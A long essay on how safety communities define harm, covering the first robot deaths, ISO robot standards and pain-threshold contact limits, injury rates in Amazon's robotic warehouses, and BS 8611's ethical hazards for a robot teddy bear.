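# How Research Communities Decide Which Failures Count as Safety Problems: Robots, Driverless Cars and Language Models

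## What makes a failure a safety problem

When a driverless car cannot interpret the road ahead, it usually slows down and stops. On a narrow street, it may then block a fire engine responding to a call, even though no part of the car has broken and it has hit nobody. Engineers, regulators and fire crews can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the car has a safety problem.

Research communities disagree about which failures are safety problems because they define safety differently. People who make machines safe work from a list of failures they must prevent, and any such list omits some harms. Engineers drew up a list for industrial robots after the first deaths on factory floors, then later for self-driving cars, and later still for language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots. Each field added some harms late or not at all, including discrimination,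 gradual physical or mental harm, and emotional dependence on a machine.

### Failure, hazard, harm and risk

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system departs from what it should do, such as a brake not engaging or a robot arm moving while a worker is within its reach. Harm is the actual damage. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and it can exist when nothing has failed. The blade of a working saw, for example, is a hazard. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an engineer can rank a rare death above a frequent bruise.

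In the blocked street, the stationary car is the hazard. The harm is any injury or damage the fire causes during the delay, and the risk depends on how often cars stop in front of fire engines and how much harm each minute of delay causes. The failure mode is harder to name because it depends on what the car should do. If it should simply stop whenever it is unsure, it behaved correctly, but if it should also keep clear of emergency vehicles, it failed. Somebody has to write down what the car should do, and a team focused on collisions may never think of fire engines.

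Much of industry defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) take this definition as their baseline in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. It comes from safety science, which studies accidents and their prevention in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Nobody can remove every risk from a working machine, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli point out that no universal threshold exists. The acceptable level varies with the industry and the application, and it depends partly on value judgements.

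The harms in the definition are narrower than they sound. Safety engineers have mostly taken harm to health to mean death, broken bones, burns, trauma and severe psychological injury. They also study milder mental effects, such as the overload of a pilot who faces too many cockpit displays, but largely because an overloaded pilot reacts late. Harm to property means damage to equipment and infrastructure. Safety engineers have started giving more weight to pollution and habitat loss more recently.

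Fearnley and Habli attribute the definition's focus on these harms to the limits of older systems, which followed fixed rules, had few connections to one another and reached a limited number of people, and so could do only limited damage. Their main claim is that the meaning of "safety" has widened as AI systems have outgrown those limits. This surely explains part of the focus but not all of it, since simple machines have always been able to deafen the people who worked beside them or pollute the air of one neighbourhood and not another. The definition also underlies IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and a company that complies with such a standard can often use that as evidence that it has met its legal duties. A company can therefore overlook a harm outside the definition and still comply with the standard.

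### Social, cumulative and relational harm

Social harm is harm to groups or institutions, such as when a hiring program marks down applications from women. A single rejection can't prove this bias, which someone can see only by looking at many rejections together.

Cumulative harm builds up over many events, each of which may be too small to count as a failure. A press operator may lose most of her hearing to noise over twenty years without having an injury she could have reported on any single day.

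Relational harm arises from a continuing relationship with a machine. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might gradually stop seeing friends, even if every reply is polite and accurate.

The baseline definition treats the three examples differently. Hearing loss is bodily harm, so nothing in the definition justifies ignoring it, though it is easy to miss because it doesn't happen on a particular date. Discrimination in hiring falls outside the definition because it doesn't damage health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli say safety engineers have treated injustice, if at all, as a peripheral or contributory matter, but don't accuse them of indifference to it. The lonely chatbot user is a borderline case. Depression is a health problem, but a shrinking circle of friends may not be, and much depends on how severe a psychological injury must be to count.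 The definition's wording therefore explains some omissions but not others. To understand the others, it helps to look at how people come to pick out one problem and pass over another, which sociologists have studied for decades, mostly in cases unrelated to AI.

### How some problems get chosen

In the classic case, drink-driving, Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) examined how Americans came to blame the person who drank and then drove. The same death has other causes. The car may have crushed its occupants at a speed they could have survived in a better one, the road may have had a tree too close to a bend, and the town may have offered no way home from the bar except by car. Each cause calls for a different remedy and requires someone different to pay for it. Which cause gets treated as the problem depends on what Gusfield called ownership. A group owns a public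 problem when others accept its account of what the problem is and what to do about it. If the owners see a problem of bad drivers, then researchers study drivers, police arrest drivers and legislators write laws about drivers. This work produces more facts about drivers, and people stop considering the part played by car makers and road builders.

*The Culture of Public Problems* also separates causal responsibility, which concerns what brought the crash about, from political responsibility, which concerns who has to do something about it. The two need not fall on the same party. A drunk driver may cause a crash and be to blame for it, and a legislature may still require manufacturers to fit stronger doors. The sociologist Barry Schwartz stressed in a review that Gusfield did not deny that alcohol contributes to road accidents or that something must be done about it. The owners of a problem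 can be right about one cause, and their being right can draw attention away from other causes that are just as real.

A group can own a problem only if people are paying attention to it. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, start from the fact that attention is limited. A newspaper has a limited number of columns, and a legislature has a limited number of days in session. They call this limit an arena's carrying capacity, and problems compete for places within it. A problem that wins a place in one arena has a better chance in the next, because journalists, politicians and campaigners watch one another. It needs fresh drama to keep its place. On their account, a problem can therefore gain attention without getting worse. Climate scientists in the United States, for instance, had trouble interesting the public in global warming until the extraordinary heat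 and drought of the summer of 1988. According to a summary by Geels and Penna, reproduced on the web page *Celebrity status*, a few problems reach celebrity status, professionals and activists sustain a larger number, and most remain marginal.

The model fits newspapers and parliaments better than committees of engineers, whose members care less about drama and may spend years on one clause. But committees also have a limited number of meetings, and they take up the accidents that people bring to them. Hearing loss that develops over twenty years never becomes news the way a robot arm crushing a man does on the day it happens.

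Once people recognise a problem, someone has to name and classify it. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) examines this work in the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and statisticians around the world use to code causes of illness and death. The original list had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use. Cases that matched no entry went into residual categories such as "not elsewhere classified". Statisticians can count a named disease, compare it between countries and notice when it spreads, but they can do very little with a residual category, because its cases share only the fact that they fitted nowhere else.

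Work can go unrecorded in the same way as disease, and recording it can have drawbacks even for the people who want it recorded. Hospital records had boxes for diagnoses and doctors' procedures but none for calming a frightened patient, so accountants included nursing in the price of the bed. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room," one nurse told Bowker and Star. Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa responded with their own classification, which at first listed 336 nursing tasks. It made the work visible, but it also made nurses easier to monitor and their job easier to divide among lower-paid staff.

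Bowker and Star describe another effect, which they call convergence. People who use a classification collect the records it has room for, and those records then seem to confirm it. Their example is a health system in which doctors record only physical signs of illness and offer only physical treatments. In such a system, schizophrenia can only be a chemical imbalance, because nobody has recorded anything that would suggest otherwise. A safety team that logs only injuries could likewise conclude, in good faith, that its machines cause no other harm.

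Some records do not exist because nobody did the research. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that social movements or civic groups think worth doing but that remains unfunded, unfinished or ignored. One of their cases is chlorine. Regulators in the United States and Canada restrict industrial chemicals one at a time, on proof that each does harm. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the two governments, wanted them to treat chlorinated chemicals as a class and presume them all dangerous, leaving industry to show which were both safe and indispensable. There were many thousands of these substances, counting by-products, so no laboratory could have done the one-by-one research that the existing rules seemed to promise. Regulators still kept to single substances. Even the 2001 international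 treaty on persistent pollutants followed the old method. All twelve chemicals on its first list contained chlorine, but the negotiators had picked each one on its individual record.

A second case from Frickel and colleagues concerns how long a measurement lasts. People who lived beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana collected air in cheap samplers called buckets. These fill within minutes, so residents could sample the air at its worst, during a flare or after an accident. In 2001 a local group reported that one sample, from near a refinery in New Sarpy, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State officials would not accept such comparisons because the legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. They were right that a few minutes of bad air cannot show that an average has exceeded its limit. But the residents wanted to know whether short peaks were making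 them ill, and because the standard used averages, no official had to find out. The residents did make some progress. Their figures had some credibility because they used the same laboratory method as the regulators, and in 2002 Shell began its own air-monitoring programme in the nearby town of Norco, although it designed the programme around long-term averages.

Industry isn't responsible for all such gaps. Some of the alcohol researchers whom Joanna Kempner interviewed for the same article wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because they expected an outcry from people who regard abstinence as the only cure. The article's four case studies, based mainly on interviews and fieldwork, show how research can go undone but don't measure how often it does.

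### Four questions to ask of a definition

A harm may be left off a list for a good reason. One is that long lists are hard to use. Bowker and Star mention a 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death whose 8,300 terms allowed 34 million combinations; complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. They hold that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and that this is unavoidable and not in itself bad. Another reason is the limits of available methods. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) want AI safety assessments to cover psychological harm but would exclude systemic harms such as entrenched discrimination, arguing that current safety methods cannot handle them. That judgement is open to dispute, but it differs from an oversight because they give a reason for it. It also matters whether anyone else deals with a harm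 that safety engineers set aside, as the courts do with discrimination in hiring.

Four questions help to tell a choice from an oversight, and the blocked fire engine can serve as a trial for each.

1. What counts as an event? A collision has a time and a place, and somebody files a report. If the company's forms cover only collisions, a car that stands still in the wrong street has not done anything.
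2. Who or what do people name as the cause? The candidates include the software, the staff who supervise the car from a distance, the van whose driver parked opposite, and the city that let the cars in. Whoever owns the problem will tend to settle on one of them.
3. What can anyone measure? A fire department can time a delay of four minutes. It can seldom show what the four minutes did to the person upstairs, and a harm without a number is at a disadvantage wherever people compare risks.
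4. Who must answer for it? This is Gusfield's political responsibility, and it can remain open after everyone has agreed on the cause. The company may accept that its car blocked the street and still maintain that keeping streets clear for fire engines is the city's job.

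## Industrial robots and harm as bodily injury, 1979 to 2016

The engineers who first worked on robot safety had little reason to ask what counts as a safety event, because a machine hit or crushed a worker, who died or went to hospital. Industrial robots are programmable machines, most of them jointed arms, that move parts or tools through a stored sequence of motions. The first one in the United States started work in 1961, and by 1982 the country had about 6,200, according to the CDC report *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*. These arms sweep through a large space around their base with a great deal of energy, and people nearby can't easily predict when or where they will move.

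### Two first deaths

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan, died in January 1979. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he had entered a robotic storage area to look into a malfunction when one of the system's transfer vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* dates the accident a day earlier than the court does and says the robot's arm hit him on the head as he fetched a part. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) adds that the machine kept running and that nobody found him for another half hour. Williams's family sued the manufacturer, Litton, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million, and Litton later settled for less.

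Safety researchers studied the other death closely. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, investigated it for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research institute for workplace safety. The victim was a 34-year-old die-cast operator at a Michigan firm that supplied the car industry. His robot took a casting out of a die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank and inserted it into a trimming press, a cycle of 27 programmed steps that lasted about a minute. A safety rail ran along two sides of the work area, with an interlocked gate that stopped the robot when opened. There were gaps of 32 and 19 inches between the ends of the rail and the neighbouring machines. A steel "safety pole", four inches thick, stood inside the work area and was intended to stop the arm if it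 swung out of control.

On Saturday 21 July 1984 the operator went inside while the robot was running. Nobody knows why, though he had an air hose with him and colleagues thought he might have wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole, where it stalled but kept pressing on his chest. The man at the next machine heard the hose hissing steadily for ten or fifteen minutes and went to look. Co-workers could not free the operator with the robot's hand-held control unit, but the director of manufacturing freed him with a unit from another robot. The operator's heart had stopped. He died of brain damage five days later, and the coroner found no visible sign of crushing.

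Although Williams had died five years earlier, Sanderson and colleagues call the operator's death in 1984 the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States. CDC more cautiously called it the first documented case "based on information available to NIOSH". Williams's death was already on the public record. The jury in his case had reached its verdict, and on 14 July 1984, a week before the robot pinned the operator, Ford was asking a Michigan court to throw out a claim by Litton over the accident that killed Williams.

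No NIOSH author explains the omission, but the definition of a robot may be part of the reason. Sanderson and colleagues used a trade body's definition of a robot as a reprogrammable, multi-functional manipulator, which may not have covered a vehicle inside a storage system. NIOSH may also have been unaware of the case. It learned of the 1984 death only because the county coroner reported it through a voluntary scheme. NIOSH researchers have since adopted the 1979 date, which Layne gives without comment.

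### The operator and the pole

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the major factor in the accident "may have been the victim's behavior". The victim had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier, and the course had covered the rule against entering the robot's work area while the robot was running. Coworkers who had seen him inside before had also warned him.

Four deaths in Japan supported the conclusion. One repairman climbed over a safety fence, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and a fourth was within reach of a welding robot when a colleague switched it on. Sanderson and colleagues found the same pattern in all five cases: an experienced worker went in to fix a problem, bypassed a safety measure, and was struck from behind and crushed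 against other equipment. They admitted that five cases are few. The fourth Japanese death also fits the pattern poorly, at least on their short description, because a colleague, not the victim, started the robot.

In their own findings, the equipment played a larger part than the conclusion suggests. Without the pole, the robot would have had nothing to pin the operator against, and neither he nor his managers had noticed the danger. He could have walked in through a gap in the rail. The robot kept pushing because its program had no routine for reversing when it met an obstacle, although one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. Injury surveys support this reading. CDC cites figures attributing 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden to unauthorised entry. The largest share in both countries happened during programming or repair, when people had to work close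 to the machine.

The investigators acted on this evidence by advising firms to replace rails with complete fences and to stop using safety posts. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, NIOSH's December 1984 warning to industry, puts its recommendations on design before those on training and supervision. NIOSH therefore asked for better machines even though it blamed the operator. But blaming the operator left the impression that a worker who followed the rules would be safe, which the injury surveys contradict.

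The courts handled responsibility for Williams's death differently. Litton argued that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the machinery was locked off, and that Ford should therefore cover what Litton had paid. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because workers' compensation law shielded employers from such suits and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. Litton, as the manufacturer, had to bear the cost whether or not Ford had kept its promises. The compensation statute thus produced the same separation of causal from political responsibility that Gusfield found in drink-driving.

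Sanderson and colleagues also called for psychological research. They thought that automation might leave workers bored and inclined to invent tasks, and that people who spent more time with robots than with colleagues might come to see them as more than machines. The dead man had nicknamed his robot "Robby". The researchers worried that a worker who thought of the robot as a teammate would pay less attention to its dangers. Boredom and attachment mattered to them because either could put a person in the path of the arm. Nobody suggested that attachment to a robot might itself be a harm, as later researchers would suggest about robots in the home.

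### Writing the hazards down

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) traces the American standard, R15.06, to 1982. The operator's death in 1984 therefore cannot have prompted it, though it was the kind of accident the drafters had in mind. A 1984 draft, which Sanderson and colleagues quote, called for safeguards in proportion to the hazard and for a slow speed on every robot capable of hazardous motion. Nobody had yet done the experiments to find out what speed was slow enough. The first edition came out in 1986, and the standard has always been voluntary. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, has no rules specific to robots, and its *Robotics* lists R15.06 as guidance alongside its general rules on machinery.

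The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, followed in 1992 with *Manipulating industrial robots*, better known as ISO 10218. It defines a hazard as a situation that may lead to "an injury or damage to health", and risk as the probability of an injury combined with its severity. Neither definition includes property or the environment, which are part of the general definition of safety.

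The second definition also leaves out damage to health, which the first includes. The standard lists noise as a source of hazards, but deafness that develops over twenty years is damage to health and not obviously an injury. An engineer who follows the wording closely therefore has a hazard with no risk to calculate. The committee may not have meant anything by the difference, but the wording suits accidents better than harm that develops slowly.

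The list has nine groups of hazard sources:

- failures of protective devices, power supplies or control circuits
- moving parts that can trap or crush
- stored energy
- electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic power
- dangerous atmospheres, materials or conditions, such as explosive gas or extreme heat
- noise
- interference, including vibration and shock
- human errors
- moving, handling or replacing the robot

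ISO presented the items on this list as examples, so an engineer could add others. The entry on human error is the most detailed, with eight kinds of activity, from design to maintenance, in which people might make mistakes. People therefore appear on the list mainly as a source of hazards, and they include designers and programmers as well as operators.

ISO's main rule was that nobody should be in the safeguarded space, the area enclosed by fences, light curtains or other protective devices, during automatic operation. The committee accepted that programmers and maintenance workers sometimes had to go in while the power was on. It prescribed other protections for them, including a hand-held control with an emergency stop and a button they had to hold down for the robot to move. Reduced speed was limited to 250 millimetres per second, although the standard allowed faster movement for some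 tasks under additional controls.

The standard has a separate clause on ergonomics, the fitting of work to the human body and mind. Designers must take account of people's size, posture, strength and movements, and must make controls easy to use. The stated purpose is to make tasks easier and so reduce human error. Under this clause, an awkward control panel matters because someone may press the wrong button. The clause does not mention the sore shoulder that the panel may cause after some years. Boredom, stress and attachment to the machine do not appear in the definitions, the list of hazard sources or the ergonomics clause. The standard includes fences, interlocks and slow speeds, but those three parts show no sign of the research on psychological factors that Sanderson and colleagues wanted.

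### Robots without fences

Fences are poorly suited to work that a person and a robot do together. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are meant to share a workspace with people. The robot provides endurance and accuracy, and the person does whatever needs dexterity or judgement. Without a fence, contact becomes likely, so engineers have to decide how hard a robot may touch someone.

The German accident insurers paid for a study of how much pressure on the body causes pain. The University of Mainz and the insurers' own research institute completed it in 2014, and DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises it. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body, in three rounds. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a machine pressed a square plunger with rounded edges, 14 millimetres across, against the body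 with slowly increasing force, and the subject pushed a button when the pressure became painful.

The pain thresholds varied widely by body part and by person. The median subject felt pain at 15 newtons on the chewing muscle, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag of flour, and at 58 newtons on the pad of the index finger. At the fingertip, one subject in ten reported pain below 35 newtons and one in ten felt none until the force exceeded 102. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than others. In 12,047 measurements the researchers counted 16 bruises, all minor, and concluded that the pain threshold was a safe limit for clamping healthy people. They warned against applying the results to people who were ill.

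The standard-setters wanted to prevent injury but used pain as a substitute. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* that nobody had accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, and experimenters could not injure volunteers to get them. Pain begins at lower forces than injury does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Park and colleagues ran a similar test on 90 Korean men, whom they had to teach what to report, using examples such as a pain half as bad as the worst moment of shutting a toe in a door. They found no severe skin damage in 4,050 photographs.

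Pain, a subjective experience, entered robot safety because researchers could quantify it. DGUV describes the pain threshold as a mental stress variable that the brain perceives and evaluates. Fear of the robot is also a mental reaction, but it was not a useful proxy for tissue damage.

DGUV passed the Mainz results to the ISO committee, which published them in 2016 as part of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. Its contact limits cover 29 body locations. Behrens and colleagues report in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that the Mainz study supplied only the pressure limits for clamping by a fairly narrow part of the robot. The limits for impacts and for contact with blunt surfaces were preliminary estimates from older literature.

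The Mainz-based limits also sit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so three people in four would already have felt pain by the time the robot reached the limit. The margin between pain and injury still protects them from damage, but women are more likely to be hurt at some points on the body, where their pain thresholds are lower than men's. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people of both sexes and built a statistical model that adjusts the limits to the proportion of men in a workforce. Their proposed limits assume that 70% of workers are men.

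### A speed limit for the chest

An engineer who installs a cobot needs to know how fast it may move. ISO/TS 15066 converts force into speed with a simple model of a collision, in which the robot is one mass, the body part is another, and the tissue between them acts as a spring:

v = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

Here v is the robot's highest allowed speed relative to the person, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses into one. The formula follows from conservation of energy. The energy of the approach is ½μv², and the tissue, treated as a spring, stores F²/2k when it is compressed until it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the limit.

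The specification lists an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest. The force limit is 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts that carries 2 kilograms has an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

1. The reduced mass comes from 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/10 = 0.125, so μ = 8 kilograms.
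2. The square root of 8 × 25,000 is about 447.
3. The speed limit is 280/447, or about 0.63 metres per second.

That is roughly half walking pace. A heavier robot must go slower, but μ cannot exceed the chest's 40 kilograms however massive the robot is, so the limit never falls below 0.28 metres per second. This happens to be close to the 0.25 metres per second that ISO had chosen in 1992.

Real tissue is not a perfect spring, and Behrens and colleagues call a similar model a considerable simplification. The formula also assumes that the person is free to move when hit. A worker with his back against a pole is not, so an engineer also has to check the limit for squeezing, which is lower. Under that limit, the Michigan robot would have had to stop pushing at 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

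Basing the limit on pain rather than injury greatly lowers the permitted speed. Behrens and colleagues report early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. Because speed in the formula rises in proportion to force, a limit based on bruising would let the same robot approach the chest at nearly 1.9 metres per second. They expect pain limits to make cobots slow and, for the sake of productivity, want robotics researchers to discuss whether future standards should permit somewhat more severe contact. Workers might reasonably object to a machine that occasionally bruises them.

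The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed the previously separate specification, as ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported. The 1992 standard was about ten pages long. The second part of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has 223 pages and includes a clause on assessing the risk of contact between operators and moving parts. In September 2026 the European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

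### Deaths and injuries since 1992

Layne searched a US census of workplace deaths and found 41 between 1992 and 2017 that involved robots. There were seven in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. Over roughly the same time, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths stayed flat as robots multiplied, as one would hope if fences, interlocks and better design were working.

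The comparison is rough because it sets American deaths against worldwide installations and gives no death rate per robot. The count is also uncertain. The census had no code for robots, so Layne had to search short descriptions of each accident for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and he thinks he missed some cases. An earlier NIOSH count, reported in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. Sanderson and colleagues had asked in 1986 for a universal definition of a robot so that people could count the injuries, but Layne still had none more than thirty years later.

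At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. In 1992, ISO had allowed people inside the safeguarded space for this work. Most of the machines were stationary robots of the traditional kind, so the deaths provide little evidence about whether the contact limits for cobots work. For traditional robots, Layne recommends the old remedy, which is that workers stay outside the fence until they have shut off and locked the power.

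Less serious injuries became rarer in at least one state. Suresh and colleagues identified 1,076 robot-related workers' compensation claims in Ohio from 2001 to 2020. The yearly number fell by 51% over the period, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. They suggest that the standards were perhaps partly responsible. The figures are not adjusted for the number of workers or robots, so a decline in factory employment could explain part of the drop. About 58% of the claims involved contact with an object or equipment, the kind of accident that fences and force limits are designed to prevent. About a fifth were for overexertion and similar strains, from work such as lifting parts or loading the robot.

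## Robots in warehouses and homes, 2014 to 2026

Fences and force limits cannot prevent strains like those in the Ohio claims, because a robot can contribute to a strain without touching anyone. The best evidence comes from warehouses. Amazon began using robots in its warehouses in 2014. In its robotic warehouses, machines carry tall shelving units to employees, who put goods on the shelves or take them off. The robots save these employees long walks and some heavy lifting, but the remaining work is more repetitive, and managers can expect more of it per hour.

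### Faster work at Amazon

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, analysed yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work and non-severe otherwise. Severe injuries include broken bones and bad falls. Most non-severe ones are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put a worker on lighter duties. Compared with traditional warehouses, robotic ones had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, relative to the size of the workforce. Taken at face value, those figures mean that total injuries rise if fewer than about two-thirds of the injuries in a traditional warehouse are severe.

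The researchers attribute at least part of the rise to faster work. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, they also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older warehouses. Some also reported targets two or three times as high, and work so repetitive that they burned out or stopped paying attention.

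Amazon did not choose sites for robots at random, so the two groups of warehouses may differ in other ways, such as the age of the building or the goods inside. Burtch and his co-authors therefore looked at the busiest periods, around Prime Day and Black Friday. They combined three comparisons: busy periods with ordinary ones, robotic sites with traditional ones, and sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures. This removes the effects of permanent differences between buildings and of a holiday rush that affects every site equally. Sprains and strains rose more at the robotic sites when orders peaked, as one would expect if fast work caused them. This makes differences between the buildings a less likely explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the robots from that of the targets that came with them. Sites may also have handled injured people differently. A warehouse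 that finds light duties for someone with a bad back will report fewer severe injuries than one that sends her home.

An earlier investigation seemed to find the opposite. Reveal, the news outlet of the Center for Investigative Reporting, obtained Amazon's internal records for more than 150 warehouses. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that the rate of serious injuries was over 50% higher at the robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. But Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or restricted duties, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon warehouses robots higher injury rates report reveal*. If a packer sprains a wrist and moves to light work, Reveal counts the injury as serious, while the later study counts it as non-severe. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Tech Brew's *Injury rates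 were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Amazon also disputed the label "serious" and argued that its generous recovery time inflated the numbers. Whether robots made these warehouses safer thus depends on which injuries count as serious.

The hazard was the pace of the work, which managers set. The strains could occur even when the robot worked as its designers intended, bringing the right shelf to the right person on time and without hitting anyone. An investigator looking for a failure mode in the machine would not have found one. *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, a page on the website of the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, says Reveal's records suggested that robots made employees less safe because managers responded to them by raising quotas.

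The employer was therefore answerable for the strains, but robot standards do little to limit an employer's quotas. They place duties on the firms that build and install robots, and those firms rarely decide how many items another company's employees must pick in an hour. Amazon is unusual because it both builds the robots and sets the quotas. Its robotics chief told Fortune (2019) that ergonomic design is part of its systems from the beginning. That may well be true, but a shelf that arrives at a comfortable height can still arrive too often. OSHA, the workplace regulator, recommended extra rest breaks and rotation between jobs to address the pace, and Amazon tried such measures without adopting them widely, according to The Verge Today. The labour scholar Thomas Kochan, quoted in OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*, wants firms to design the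 technology and the work together, so that engineers and managers are both responsible for the pace.

### Two standards for robots near people

Injury records included strains among warehouse workers, but nobody kept comparable records of how living with a robot affected people's emotional attachments. When standards bodies began to address robots outside the factory, they divided the subject in two.

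ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually called ISO 13482, covers servant robots that move around a home, robots that physically assist their users, and robots that carry people. It sorts hazards under fifteen headings, from battery charging to navigation errors. Wrong decisions by the robot and people not noticing a robot are among those with no counterpart in the 1992 list for factory robots. The committee admitted that nobody had complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts. It hoped later editions would include better data on children, elderly people and pregnant women, whom factory standards had hardly needed to consider.

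One heading in the standard covers "stress, posture and usage", so the committee gave some thought to the user's state of mind. But Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Who Owns the Robot?* that the standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety.

In 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It defines ethical harm as anything that threatens people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. The guide describes 20 ethical hazards and risks, including addiction, deception, loss of privacy and loss of employment. It treats emotional dependence and job losses under the same scheme of hazard, risk and mitigation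 that engineers already used for crushing and burns.

But they did not enter it as safety problems. In the scope of the revised edition, *BS 8611:2023*, BSI leaves "safety elements" to safety standards and treats psychological and social hazards as ethical ones. BSI also counts physical hazards as ethical hazards, so its ethical category includes safety, but a company could meet every safety standard for its robot without consulting BS 8611.

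### The robot teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tested the approach on an imaginary product, a teddy bear called RoboTed. It recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings, and shuffles or crawls across the floor. An online chatbot supplies its conversation. Its eyes are cameras, and parents can use the toy to watch, listen to and speak to their child remotely.

The assessment lists thirteen hazards. Only two are physical: somebody may trip over the bear, or its battery may overheat. Six concern privacy, security and the environment, and five are psychological.

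| Psychological hazard | What might happen | Level | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a function that makes the bear "need to sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep language that suggests feelings out of the chatbot |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal when they are, and use their own voices |
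| Over-trust by the parents | They rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Uncanny valley | An almost lifelike bear frightens the child | Low | Give it a cartoon voice and hold early trials with children |

The exercise led to the removal of the bear's child-minding function. A team that had checked only for trips and fires would have kept it, because a parent's misplaced confidence does not increase either risk. Removing it also means the child doesn't have to work out who is listening.

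The levels in the table are less precise than they look. Winfield and Winkle describe them as estimates of how likely each risk is, with no separate rating for severity, yet they reject the child-minding function because its consequences would be so serious. BS 8611 refers to the frequency and severity of *exposure* to a hazard, whereas machine-safety standards combine probability with the severity of the *harm*. BS 8611 gives assessors little help in deciding whether a rare but lasting disturbance matters more than a common, passing one.

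The data logger has a related weakness. Winfield and Winkle want every RoboTed bear to carry one so that investigators could find out what happened if the bear harmed a child physically or psychologically. To protect privacy, the logger would keep only the last few hours of data. That is enough to reconstruct a fall or a frightening remark, but it would show almost nothing of a child's gradual withdrawal from her family over a year.

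### The weaker force of guidance

BS 8611 was easy to ignore because it offers guidelines, which give a certifier nothing to check. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, distinguish guidelines, which require no particular course of action, from standards that an inspector can measure a product against, such as specifications and test methods. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements.

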